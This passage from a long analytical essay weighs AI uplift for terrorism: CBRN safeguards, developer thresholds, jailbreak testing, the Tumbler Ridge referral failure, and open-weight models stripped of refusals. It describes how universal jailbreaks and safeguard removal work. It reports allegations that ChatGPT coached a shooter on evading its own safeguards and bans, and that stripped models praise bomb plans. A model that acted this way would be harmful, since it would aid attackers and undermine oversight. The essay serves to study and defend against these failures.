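Broekaert and Clarke say there is no proof yet that the uses of AI Islamic State supporters discuss online have led to attacks. A few well-documented cases would start to provide that proof, especially if a novice working alone got stuck, solved the problem with a chatbot and then carried out a kind of attack that novices usually botch. Because a single case could be luck, a sustained fall in the failure rate of novices' more ambitious plots would be much better evidence, provided that the fall was larger among chatbot users and that investigators recorded failures as carefully as successes.

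The story of Mosul suggests another way to test the argument that practical skill limits terrorists. The argument would be much weaker if a group lost its experienced engineers but kept up the quality of its weapons with AI and newly recruited amateurs. A controlled trial could test it more safely by measuring whether beginners with AI improve at several stages of a harmless practical project or only at writing the plan.

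Sceptics would be unreasonable to wait for a visible surge in terrorism, because wars, policing and politics all affect the number of attacks and could easily hide a moderate effect of AI. The small number of known AI-assisted plots shouldn't reassure them much either. Broekaert and Clarke attribute it to a lack of public information, since authorities never discuss many foiled plots in public and seldom release full details of the others. They want counter-terrorism agencies to test their defences against unlikely but plausible attacks now, without waiting for better evidence.

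## The view that biological and chemical weapons matter most

Someone could accept most of the sceptics' case and still want strict safeguards. The sceptics' evidence comes mainly from attacks with bombs, guns and vehicles, which kill tens or hundreds of people at a time, while a deliberately released disease could kill millions. Three of the leading AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), reason roughly this way. Their safety rules give special weight to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and many biosecurity researchers share their priorities.

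This worry centres on contagious pathogens. Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease keeps spreading without further work from the attacker, so the attacker's money and skill put no firm limit on the number of deaths. Defence is also difficult. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the difficulty of building defences against some CBRN threats as a reason to protect the company's models from theft. The company is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where it expects automated defences to help.

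AI may also help more with biological weapons than with shootings, which don't require rare expertise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and suggests that only hundreds of people have it.

Chemical weapons fit the argument less well, because they don't spread from person to person. Brobst noted in Breaking Defense that bombings have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and that no terrorist has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear attack. The historical record therefore gives little reason to rank all four kinds of weapon above explosives, and the argument depends mostly on the harm a contagious agent could do in future.

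### The expected-harm argument

Expected harm is the number of people an event would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. The expected harm is then 100 deaths a year.

*Expected deaths per year = 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100*

By this measure, preventing the attack is worth as much as preventing 100 deaths from conventional attacks every year. The safeguards would rarely seem that valuable, because in 9,999 years out of 10,000 they would cost money without preventing an attack.

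The argument for safeguards on AI also depends on how much of the risk comes from AI. If the chance would be 1 in 10,000 without chatbots and they raise it by half, they add 50 expected deaths a year. Conventional terrorism might kill 5,000 people in the same year, and if chatbots raised that number by 1%, they would also add 50 deaths. The two increases would then be equal, but a small change in any of these numbers would make one larger than the other.

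The probability of a vast attack is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The chance of going 50 years without one would be 99.5% if the yearly probability were 1 in 10,000, and still 95% if it were 1 in 1,000. So 50 years without such an attack does little to show whether the expected toll is 100 deaths a year or 1,000.

People have to use judgement instead, and an estimate they consider unlikely can determine the answer. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the yearly chance is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10,000, which again gives roughly 100 expected deaths a year, nearly all of them from the estimate this person thinks is probably wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who dismissed the higher estimate entirely would get one expected death a year, and nobody has the data to show which of them is right.

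Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* acknowledges that its estimates of CBRN harm are "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. The company uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to work on first. The estimates seem reasonable for comparing one biological scenario with another, since an error common to both would not change their order. They seem less reliable for comparing pandemics with bombings, because there are decades of data on bombings and almost none on engineered pandemics.

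Multiplying an attack's probability by its death toll could also understate the danger. A million deaths in one epidemic might be worse than the same number spread over thousands of attacks, because an epidemic could overwhelm hospitals and governments. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. People who give such outcomes extra weight will rank biological weapons first even if they think a biological attack is quite unlikely.

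### How developers turn this into rules

Each company has set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's first biological and chemical threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's equivalent, called High, covers meaningful help that enables novices with a basic relevant background to create known biological or chemical threats, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its definition of the critical level, which is uplift to people with low or medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

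The companies generally compare their models with the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. This matters because a developer that compared each model only with the one before might see a series of small steps, none large enough to trigger stronger protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds. Anthropic's is for models that would let a well-funded team develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few leading specialists, and the company is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models that reach its higher level, Critical. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead added a lower "tracked" level, for CBRN attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

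If a model crosses Anthropic's first threshold, the company promises filters, exemptions only for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security against theft. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Google DeepMind requires a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model at its critical level.

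When judging that risk, Google DeepMind may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one more release, but if every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Anthropic had a similar worry when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

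Developers began applying the stronger protections before they had firm evidence that their models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic first deployed models with its biological safeguards in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach its High threshold, and in July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent as though it had done so. By August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed its first threshold but not its second, according to an account on Webull of its latest risk report.

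These decisions involve a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic revised its higher threshold in May 2026, and TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. The evidence that a model falls short of that threshold can also be disputed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to show good judgement and expert-level thinking.

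Companies can also fail to follow their own rules. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest revision as an improvement but argues that the framework still relies on DeepMind's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

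### The dispute over conventional attacks

None of the three companies has a capability threshold for help with shootings, vehicle attacks or ordinary bombings. In OpenAI's case, this follows from how it selects risks. It tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Help with an ordinary bombing would probably not count as novel, since people have long built bombs without AI.

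The companies do restrict this kind of help by other means. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its products to make weapons or explosives. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* groups high-yield explosives with CBRN as a subject for uplift testing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports six cases of conventional weapons activity, in which the company banned accounts in China, Russia and Yemen, and announces new filters for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. Most of these cases involved engineering or procurement for military projects, so they are weak evidence of how well the company would spot a lone attacker.

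Nathan Heath thinks these measures are not enough. In *Closing the Gap* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, he found that none of the three companies' risk frameworks treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk, although OpenAI does name terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. He acknowledges that the companies ban terrorist use and that OpenAI and Anthropic have included extremism in some of their published testing, but he considers this piecemeal compared with the systematic treatment that catastrophic risks receive.

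Heath finds a similar gap in government. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. He wants regular tests for terrorist misuse, a system for sharing intelligence about it, and permanent staff and funding for this work in government AI institutes. He runs a start-up that turns the results of AI safety tests into governance advice, so he could benefit if companies and governments adopted his proposals.

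Brobst goes further and asks AI companies to treat conventional threats as similarly important to CBRN threats. He wants them to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to consider how probable each threat is as well as how large. He also argues that this is in the companies' own interest, because a major attack involving AI could turn the public against the industry and bring the heavy-handed regulation it hopes to avoid.

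Developers reply that protection should be strictest where the harm would be greatest. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". This reply is persuasive against Brobst's demand for similar importance, at least for contagious pathogens. A filter strict enough for virology would also be hard to justify for every question about guns or chemistry, because it would often block hunters, novelists and students.

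The reply is much weaker against Heath. Proportionate protection would mean less protection against smaller dangers, but it doesn't explain why these have no threshold at all. Google DeepMind already accepts the principle of a lower tier for CBRN attacks that fall short of severe harm, and it could probably add one for conventional attacks without weakening its biological safeguards. Work on the two kinds of attack does compete to some extent for limited staff and money, but regularly testing whether chatbots help with bombings should require little of either from these companies.

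Heath's proposed terrorism category would overlap with the CBRN category, because it is defined by the attacker's motive rather than the kind of weapon. The existing thresholds already cover a terrorist who wants a pathogen, for example. A threshold for help with conventional attacks would fill the gap more precisely and would also cover attackers with no political aim.

### Precaution before anyone has shown uplift

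This view combines parts of the other two. Its supporters can agree with Broekaert and Clarke that AI has so far done little to raise the toll of likely attacks, and with Hadley that developers should act before the evidence is complete. Unlike Hadley and Juelich, they give more weight to rare attacks with vast numbers of victims than to common ones with few. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether to impose costly safeguards before anyone has shown that a model provides uplift.

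Learning from mistakes, as companies usually do, is risky with these weapons. A company that underestimates how much its chatbot helps bombers may find out from a failed plot or a small attack, and can then improve its safeguards. AI Lab Watch similarly expects that small-scale misuse in biology would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and that the developer could then withdraw the model. That might work for poisons, but the first clear warning of a contagious pathogen could be a catastrophic outbreak, and withdrawing the model would not stop the disease.

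The misuse Anthropic has disclosed only weakly supports precaution against terrorists. Its five biological cases involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported research, and the company did not claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern evade its controls, and said the cases did not show an imminent biological threat. They provide very little evidence about whether a terrorist with a science degree could use a chatbot to make a weapon, which is the danger the lower thresholds are meant to address. Controlled trials provide more direct evidence.

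Precautions have also restricted legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable one. The company said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, but the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

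Any estimate of expected harm should include these losses too. In the invented example, perfect safeguards on AI would save at most the 50 expected lives a year that chatbots put at risk. If they also delayed treatments that would have saved 60, they would do more harm than good. Precaution is therefore much easier to defend when filters are narrow and scientists can get access by proving who they are. Anthropic has started a verification programme for life scientists, but it says it has not yet solved the access problem for those who want to use Fable 5.

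## How well the safeguards on commercial chatbots hold

Anthropic's biology filters block some answers that would be useful to scientists, which is easier to defend if the filters also stop people who are determined to get past them. A harmful request to a commercial chatbot can meet as many as five layers of safeguards, including filters, and each layer relies on different information about the user.

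### The layers

The first safeguard is refusal, which the model learns in training. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but it can't check who the user is or what they will do with the answer. It also has to keep refusing as the conversation continues. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, reviewers reported that in long conversations the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

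Companies reinforce the training with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in seven languages, leaving out the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Without a system prompt, 94.7% of the responses were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chatbot, 99.5% were, so failures fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200. Businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, which may work less well.

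Filters are the second layer. Anthropic's biology filters are smaller AI systems called classifiers. A classifier catches only what its developers trained it to catch, so one designed for biological weapons may not block a request for help with a shooting.

A company can monitor a customer's questions for patterns across weeks of conversations, and it can close the account. But it can't see what the same person asks a rival's chatbot, and it may not notice if he comes back under another name. He also keeps any answers he got before the account was closed.

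A company can also limit who may use a model's most sensitive functions. Anthropic, for example, sells its newest model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting can establish where applicants work and what they say they are doing, but it is poor protection against a trusted scientist with bad intentions.

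The police are the last safeguard. They can visit someone, talk to the family and look for weapons, which a software company can't do. But they can act on a chat only if the company tells them about it, and the company's staff usually know little more than what the user typed.

Layers are most useful when they fail on different requests. Suppose that training stops 90% of harmful requests and that a filter stops 90% of the rest, so only 1% get through. Someone who keeps trying still has a good chance of success:

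*Chance that at least one request gets through = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^number of requests*

If each request has a 1% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 requests. If the company closes the account after ten requests, the chance is about 10%. Monitoring can therefore make weak filters much more effective, provided that the user doesn't open another account. These figures assume that each request has the same independent chance of success, which stops being true once someone finds a jailbreak that works reliably.

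### Why harmless-looking questions are hard to judge

Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning people also need it for good purposes. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would also block this work. A malicious user can also present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

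The same problem exists in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic says that whether the riskiest of these activities are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing them and with what authorisation. Neither is visible in the text of a request. Planning for an ordinary attack is probably even harder to distinguish from innocent activity, since a question about the size of a crowd could come from a caterer, a journalist or a gunman.

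Developers deal with this uncertainty by choosing how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Anthropic uses a "safety margin" of requests that its filter blocks even though they are probably innocent. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also frustrates more legitimate users. Anthropic set a wider margin for cybersecurity requests in Fable 5 than in its earlier models.

### How much effort a bypass takes

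The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers pose as attackers. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

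But the effort needed to jailbreak a model had risen sharply. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expected that a novice would need far longer.

This improvement is encouraging, but it came from two models and the most heavily defended subject. The institute also warns that a model that complies may not pose a risk, since its answer could be wrong or too hard for a beginner to use. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of mock attackers, called the time testers take to break a model "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. He said that some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to break, while others took around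 five hours.

Davies attributes the progress mostly to companies' spending on defences rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. If he is right, safeguards won't necessarily improve as models do. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses slightly less often than the company's other recent models, although with a system prompt it did about as well as the best of them.

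Attacks have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, the hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak become a less useful measure of safety than the number of suspicious requests a company allows before it intervenes. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours.

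Anthropic reported stronger results for Fable 5, which it released in June. It said the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. In its report on the model, the company called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

That caution was justified, because one jailbreak was serious enough to prompt US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by July the company had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The episode shows that thousands of hours of testing can miss an important weakness, and that a company can repair a model on its own servers within weeks.

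Fable 5.1, released in September, held up well against outside testers, but their published tests covered only hacking. A firm hired by Anthropic spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from the model alone. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to request information on 200 harmful or dual-use subjects and got something useful on two, both dual-use. Anthropic still says it doesn't expect its filters to be perfect.

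Outsiders have also tested filters during development. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the UK institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of Anthropic's system. This is good practice, because a company that tests its defences alone tends to look for weaknesses it has already thought of.

### When a bypass matters

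People disagree about what counts as breaking a safeguard. In June 2026 a well-known hacker claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on several sensitive subjects, including explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards. The hacker and Anthropic could both be right if the strongest filters were not designed to block those answers, but that would not do much to reassure someone worried about bombings.

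Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of them. The first criterion is essentially uplift, and a jailbreak that provides none is rated informational.

The same reasoning could lead companies to neglect conventional attacks. Most information about guns and vehicles is public, so almost any jailbreak on these subjects would seem to add very little. But Hadley and Klempner worry about speed, organisation and patient coaching, which a comparison with public information can easily miss. A fair score would have to compare how far people get with and without a chatbot, as well as what they could have read elsewhere.

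### How often legitimate users are refused

A chatbot that refused every request would be safe but useless, so robustness figures mean little without figures on how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the model refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the prompt from the company's chatbot.

The prompt's drawbacks seem small at that rate, but real users ask far more innocent questions than harmful ones. If a chatbot received 10,000 legitimate questions on sensitive subjects for every ten harmful requests, then at Anthropic's rates the prompt would cause 34 wrongful refusals and prevent, on average, about half a harmful answer. That tradeoff is good if the harmful answer would help someone build a weapon and the innocent users only have to rephrase a question, but worse if the refused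 users needed medical advice.

These tests also left out the filters, which probably cause most of the frustration. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards it launched with Fable 5 would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It does not say how many of those sessions were harmless. A biologist may run into the filters constantly, even if someone using the model to write letters never notices them. The August update mainly helped patients, students and doctors.

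### Biological requests and conventional attacks

Companies guard against biological misuse much better than most other kinds. Davies said his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests. He did not say how many of the other requests concerned bombs or shootings, so the thirtyfold difference is only a rough guide to protection against conventional attacks. It is still consistent with covert tests in which chatbots produced attack plans.

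The gap exists partly because developers have chosen to prioritize safeguards against catastrophic weapons. There are also practical reasons. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a category with fewer innocent uses may be easier to defend without hindering beneficial ones. Most people who need detailed help with dangerous viruses also work for institutions that can vouch for them, but no company could realistically verify everyone who asks about buildings, public events or rifles.

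A biological attack would probably require months of reliable advice, so a filter that fails occasionally would still hinder it, and the company would have many chances to notice the requests. Someone planning a simple conventional attack might need only a few answers, so a filter with the same failure rate would give less protection. The filters for conventional attacks are also weaker.

Evidence from long conversations is mixed. In simulated exchanges without a system prompt or the extra safeguards, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. Anthropic said the system prompt helped close these gaps, most clearly for biological weapons. The company scored each subject by different rules, so the results can't be used to compare how well each is protected. At least some of the extremism testing also concerned propaganda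 and role-play, so it reveals little about whether the model would help with attacks.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

According to The Logic, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people, including six children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Press reports describe the attack as a mass shooting, and the officials they quote do not call it terrorism. The case is still relevant because a company that spots a possible attacker faces much the same decision whatever the motive.

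OpenAI had detected her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. An automated system picked it up and staff then reviewed it, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the system had flagged her conversations as possible warnings of real violence. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

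Detection and review worked, but suspending Van Rootselaar's account did not keep her off the service. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after the authorities released her name. The company then shared that account with the police.

The threshold for referral was the more serious weakness. A rule that requires an imminent plan can catch someone who states a target and a date, but many people who go on to commit violence may never type either. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so it can refer a user who does not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said the company would have referred the account under the new rules.

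The timing of that change matters because, if the new rules took effect before the attack, a review of old cases under them could have brought Van Rootselaar to the attention of the police in time. The letter says only that OpenAI had consulted experts "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when the rules took effect. Solomon said OpenAI would now carry out such a review and report cases to Canada's federal police where necessary, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

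OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how its automated systems decide what to flag. These are sensible changes, although nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find grounds to act, and the attacker had eight more months to change her plans.

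A lower threshold would also cause problems. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. An automated system that flags 99 of those 100, but also 0.1% of everyone else, would flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for every real attacker. Reporting everyone flagged would overwhelm the police and expose many private conversations, and some people in distress might stop talking about it. Human reviewers have to narrow the list, and Van Rootselaar's case shows that they can wrongly remove a real attacker.

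More serious claims about the case remain allegations. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting round its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the article did not describe its sources. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) added that the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) said the journalist was still seeking answers from the company.

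*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report in November, which alleged that ChatGPT had given her advice about weapon accessories. If a court or an official inquiry confirms these accounts, the refusals and filters failed as well as the referral. OpenAI has admitted only that it knew of the account, closed it, told nobody, and missed her return.

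### Testers and real attackers

Professional testers differ from the terrorists they stand in for. They are much better at breaking chatbots than most attackers would be, and they have no reason to fear arrest. Real attackers may give up at the first refusal, but they can also try for months, use someone else's jailbreak or switch to another company's chatbot. Measuring how many hours experts need to break a chatbot doesn't show which of these is most common.

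Researchers could measure how much the safeguards obstruct people without special skills by running a trial with ordinary volunteers. They could offer a reward for completing a harmless task that a chatbot has been set to refuse, randomly assign some volunteers to a version without safeguards, and compare the two groups' completion rates. The trial would not measure how much fear of the police deters people, because volunteers would know that nothing will happen to them.

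Only company and police records can fill that gap. Developers could report how many people return after a ban for violent content, and how many stop asking after a refusal. Police could check arrested plotters' devices for refused requests and for what the suspects did next. If most plotters abandoned the refused part of their plan, that would be good evidence that safeguards deter them. If they usually found the same help elsewhere within a day, the safeguards would be useful mainly for the warnings they produce. Even these records would leave out anyone who gave up on violence and was never arrested. A company that introduces a new filter in some countries before others should therefore compare repeat attempts in countries with and without the filter.

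## Whether openly released models make those safeguards irrelevant

If a commercial chatbot refuses a request, the user can try an open-weight model instead. That model's developer never sees the requests, so refusal training is the main safeguard left, and other people can remove it.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could block the jailbreak of Fable 5 for everyone within weeks, but an open-weight developer can only publish a better version. Anyone who prefers the old one can keep it and share copies.

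No popular open-weight model seems to resist having its safeguards removed. Researchers at Waterloo in Canada and at FAR.AI tested 21 such models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Removing refusals used to take expertise, but NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it became much easier in early 2026. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because others share models with the refusals already removed.

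Counts of these models vary widely. NPR found over 6,000 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories there in September 2026, but it included anything promoted as lacking censorship or security measures. Many repositories probably hold repackaged copies of the same few models, so the growth is more informative than either total.

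### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism launched a test that compared models stripped of their safeguards with ordinary ones, using questions drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. The organisation had listed 151 such uses and tested 26 of them on 27 models. According to Hadley, four of the models were commercial and 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards third parties had removed.

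Tech Against Terrorism said it had tested the models "against almost 2,500 single-shot prompts", which could mean that each model answered almost 2,500 questions. Hadley has said elsewhere that nearly 2,500 responses were graded. The two statements agree if the organisation counted a question again each time it put it to another model. In that case, each model gave about 92 responses. If every model had answered 2,500 questions, there would have been 67,500 responses in total.

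The testers also varied the user's stated purpose, which was harmful, innocent or missing, while keeping the technical content the same. If every model got the same questions in all three versions, each was tested on only about 31 different requests, or little more than one for each kind of misuse.

Tech Against Terrorism graded separately whether a model refused and how much its answer would help. For the second grade, software searched the web on the same question and gathered what a competent person might find in a similar time. The organisation then judged what the model had added beyond those search results.

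The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then gave the content. About a third of all responses were usable, so roughly a quarter of those that were not full refusals apparently gave little or no help beyond a web search. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the stated purpose.

The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they don't explain the overall result on their own. Even if all their answers were usable, about 28% of the other models' responses must have been usable too, assuming each model got the same number of questions. Someone who got help from one of the other models would often not have needed a stripped one.

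Ordinary open-weight models did not always do worse than commercial ones. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But Falcon3's good score applies only to the version its developer released.

### What the benchmark can support

The benchmark is good evidence that many models will answer questions they should refuse, and that models stripped of their safeguards will answer nearly all of them. Real users could probably get more answers than the testers did, since the testers never asked again after a refusal. But the benchmark uses only single questions, so it can't test the patient coaching that worries Hadley most.

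The estimate that a third of responses were usable depends on judgement. Graders had to decide what counted as meaningful help and what a web search would easily find, and other experts might judge both differently. The results for individual models are also imprecise. With 92 responses, a model that gives usable answers a third of the time could easily score from 24% to 43% by chance, so small differences between models mean very little.

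The average also combines topics that differ greatly in danger. Models refused around 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons. Most people already know how to use a knife, so the low refusal rate for edged weapons is less serious than the same rate would be for explosives.

The benchmark doesn't measure uplift, because its baseline is a web search by software rather than a group of people limited to the web. That baseline is better than none, but people might find less than the software, or more if they had weeks to look.

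### The results from October

Tech Against Terrorism then expanded the test to more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100.

That is a demanding standard. A model that gave such an answer to one in every 100 requests about mass-casualty subjects would have an 87% chance of failing a test with 200 of these requests. A strict rule makes sense when one answer could contribute to many deaths, but it means the 60% failure rate can't be compared with July's figure of one usable response in three. The failure rate also depends on how many stripped models the organisation chose to include, since all of them failed.

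Kitson (2026) reported in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that a small Meta model scored 97 with its safeguards and around 3 without them. Nearly all of its safety had depended on refusals that someone else could remove. Meta responded that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal use, but it cannot see whether someone running a private copy follows those terms.

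That model dates from 2024 and is far less capable than the newest ones, so the fact that it answers is little evidence that its answers would work. Removing a model's safeguards can also make it less competent. A model with a low safety score may give excellent advice or confident nonsense.

Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremist organisations were using models stripped of their safeguards, apart from one extremist chatbot. NPR reported that, according to the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. There is little evidence of use, but that is only weak evidence that extremists aren't using these models, because people who run a model offline leave nothing for outside researchers to find.

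### The demonstration for Congress

Members of the House of Representatives saw the difference on 22 April 2026, at the closed briefing that Ogles attended. Nickel (2026) reported on the demonstration for Politico in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*. It used stripped models, despite the word "jailbroken" in the headline. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports.

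NCITE's researchers had asked an ordinary model and one with its safeguards removed for a plan to attack a public event. The first refused, and the second gave step-by-step instructions. Members could also question American and foreign models, whose names the organisers concealed. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said one model answered him "in under three seconds".

The demonstration made the problem vivid but added little to the evidence. Nickel doesn't describe checking whether the instructions would have worked or comparing them with the results of a web search. Producing a plan in three seconds doesn't show that the plan is any good. In its announcement, the committee went further and said that extremists are "increasingly turning to" unrestricted models, but a demonstration by researchers can't establish that.

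Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, was more worried about the encouragement that some models give once stripped of their safeguards. He told NPR that they respond to a user's idea of building a bomb with cheerful praise, which might draw an isolated person further toward violence. His concern fits the case of Chail, whose chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen.

### How far behind open models are

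People who defend open release point out that the best open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial ones. That is still true, but the gap is now a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each open-weight model on a general index and looked for the first public commercial model to reach it:

*Lag = today's date − date when a commercial model first reached the same score*

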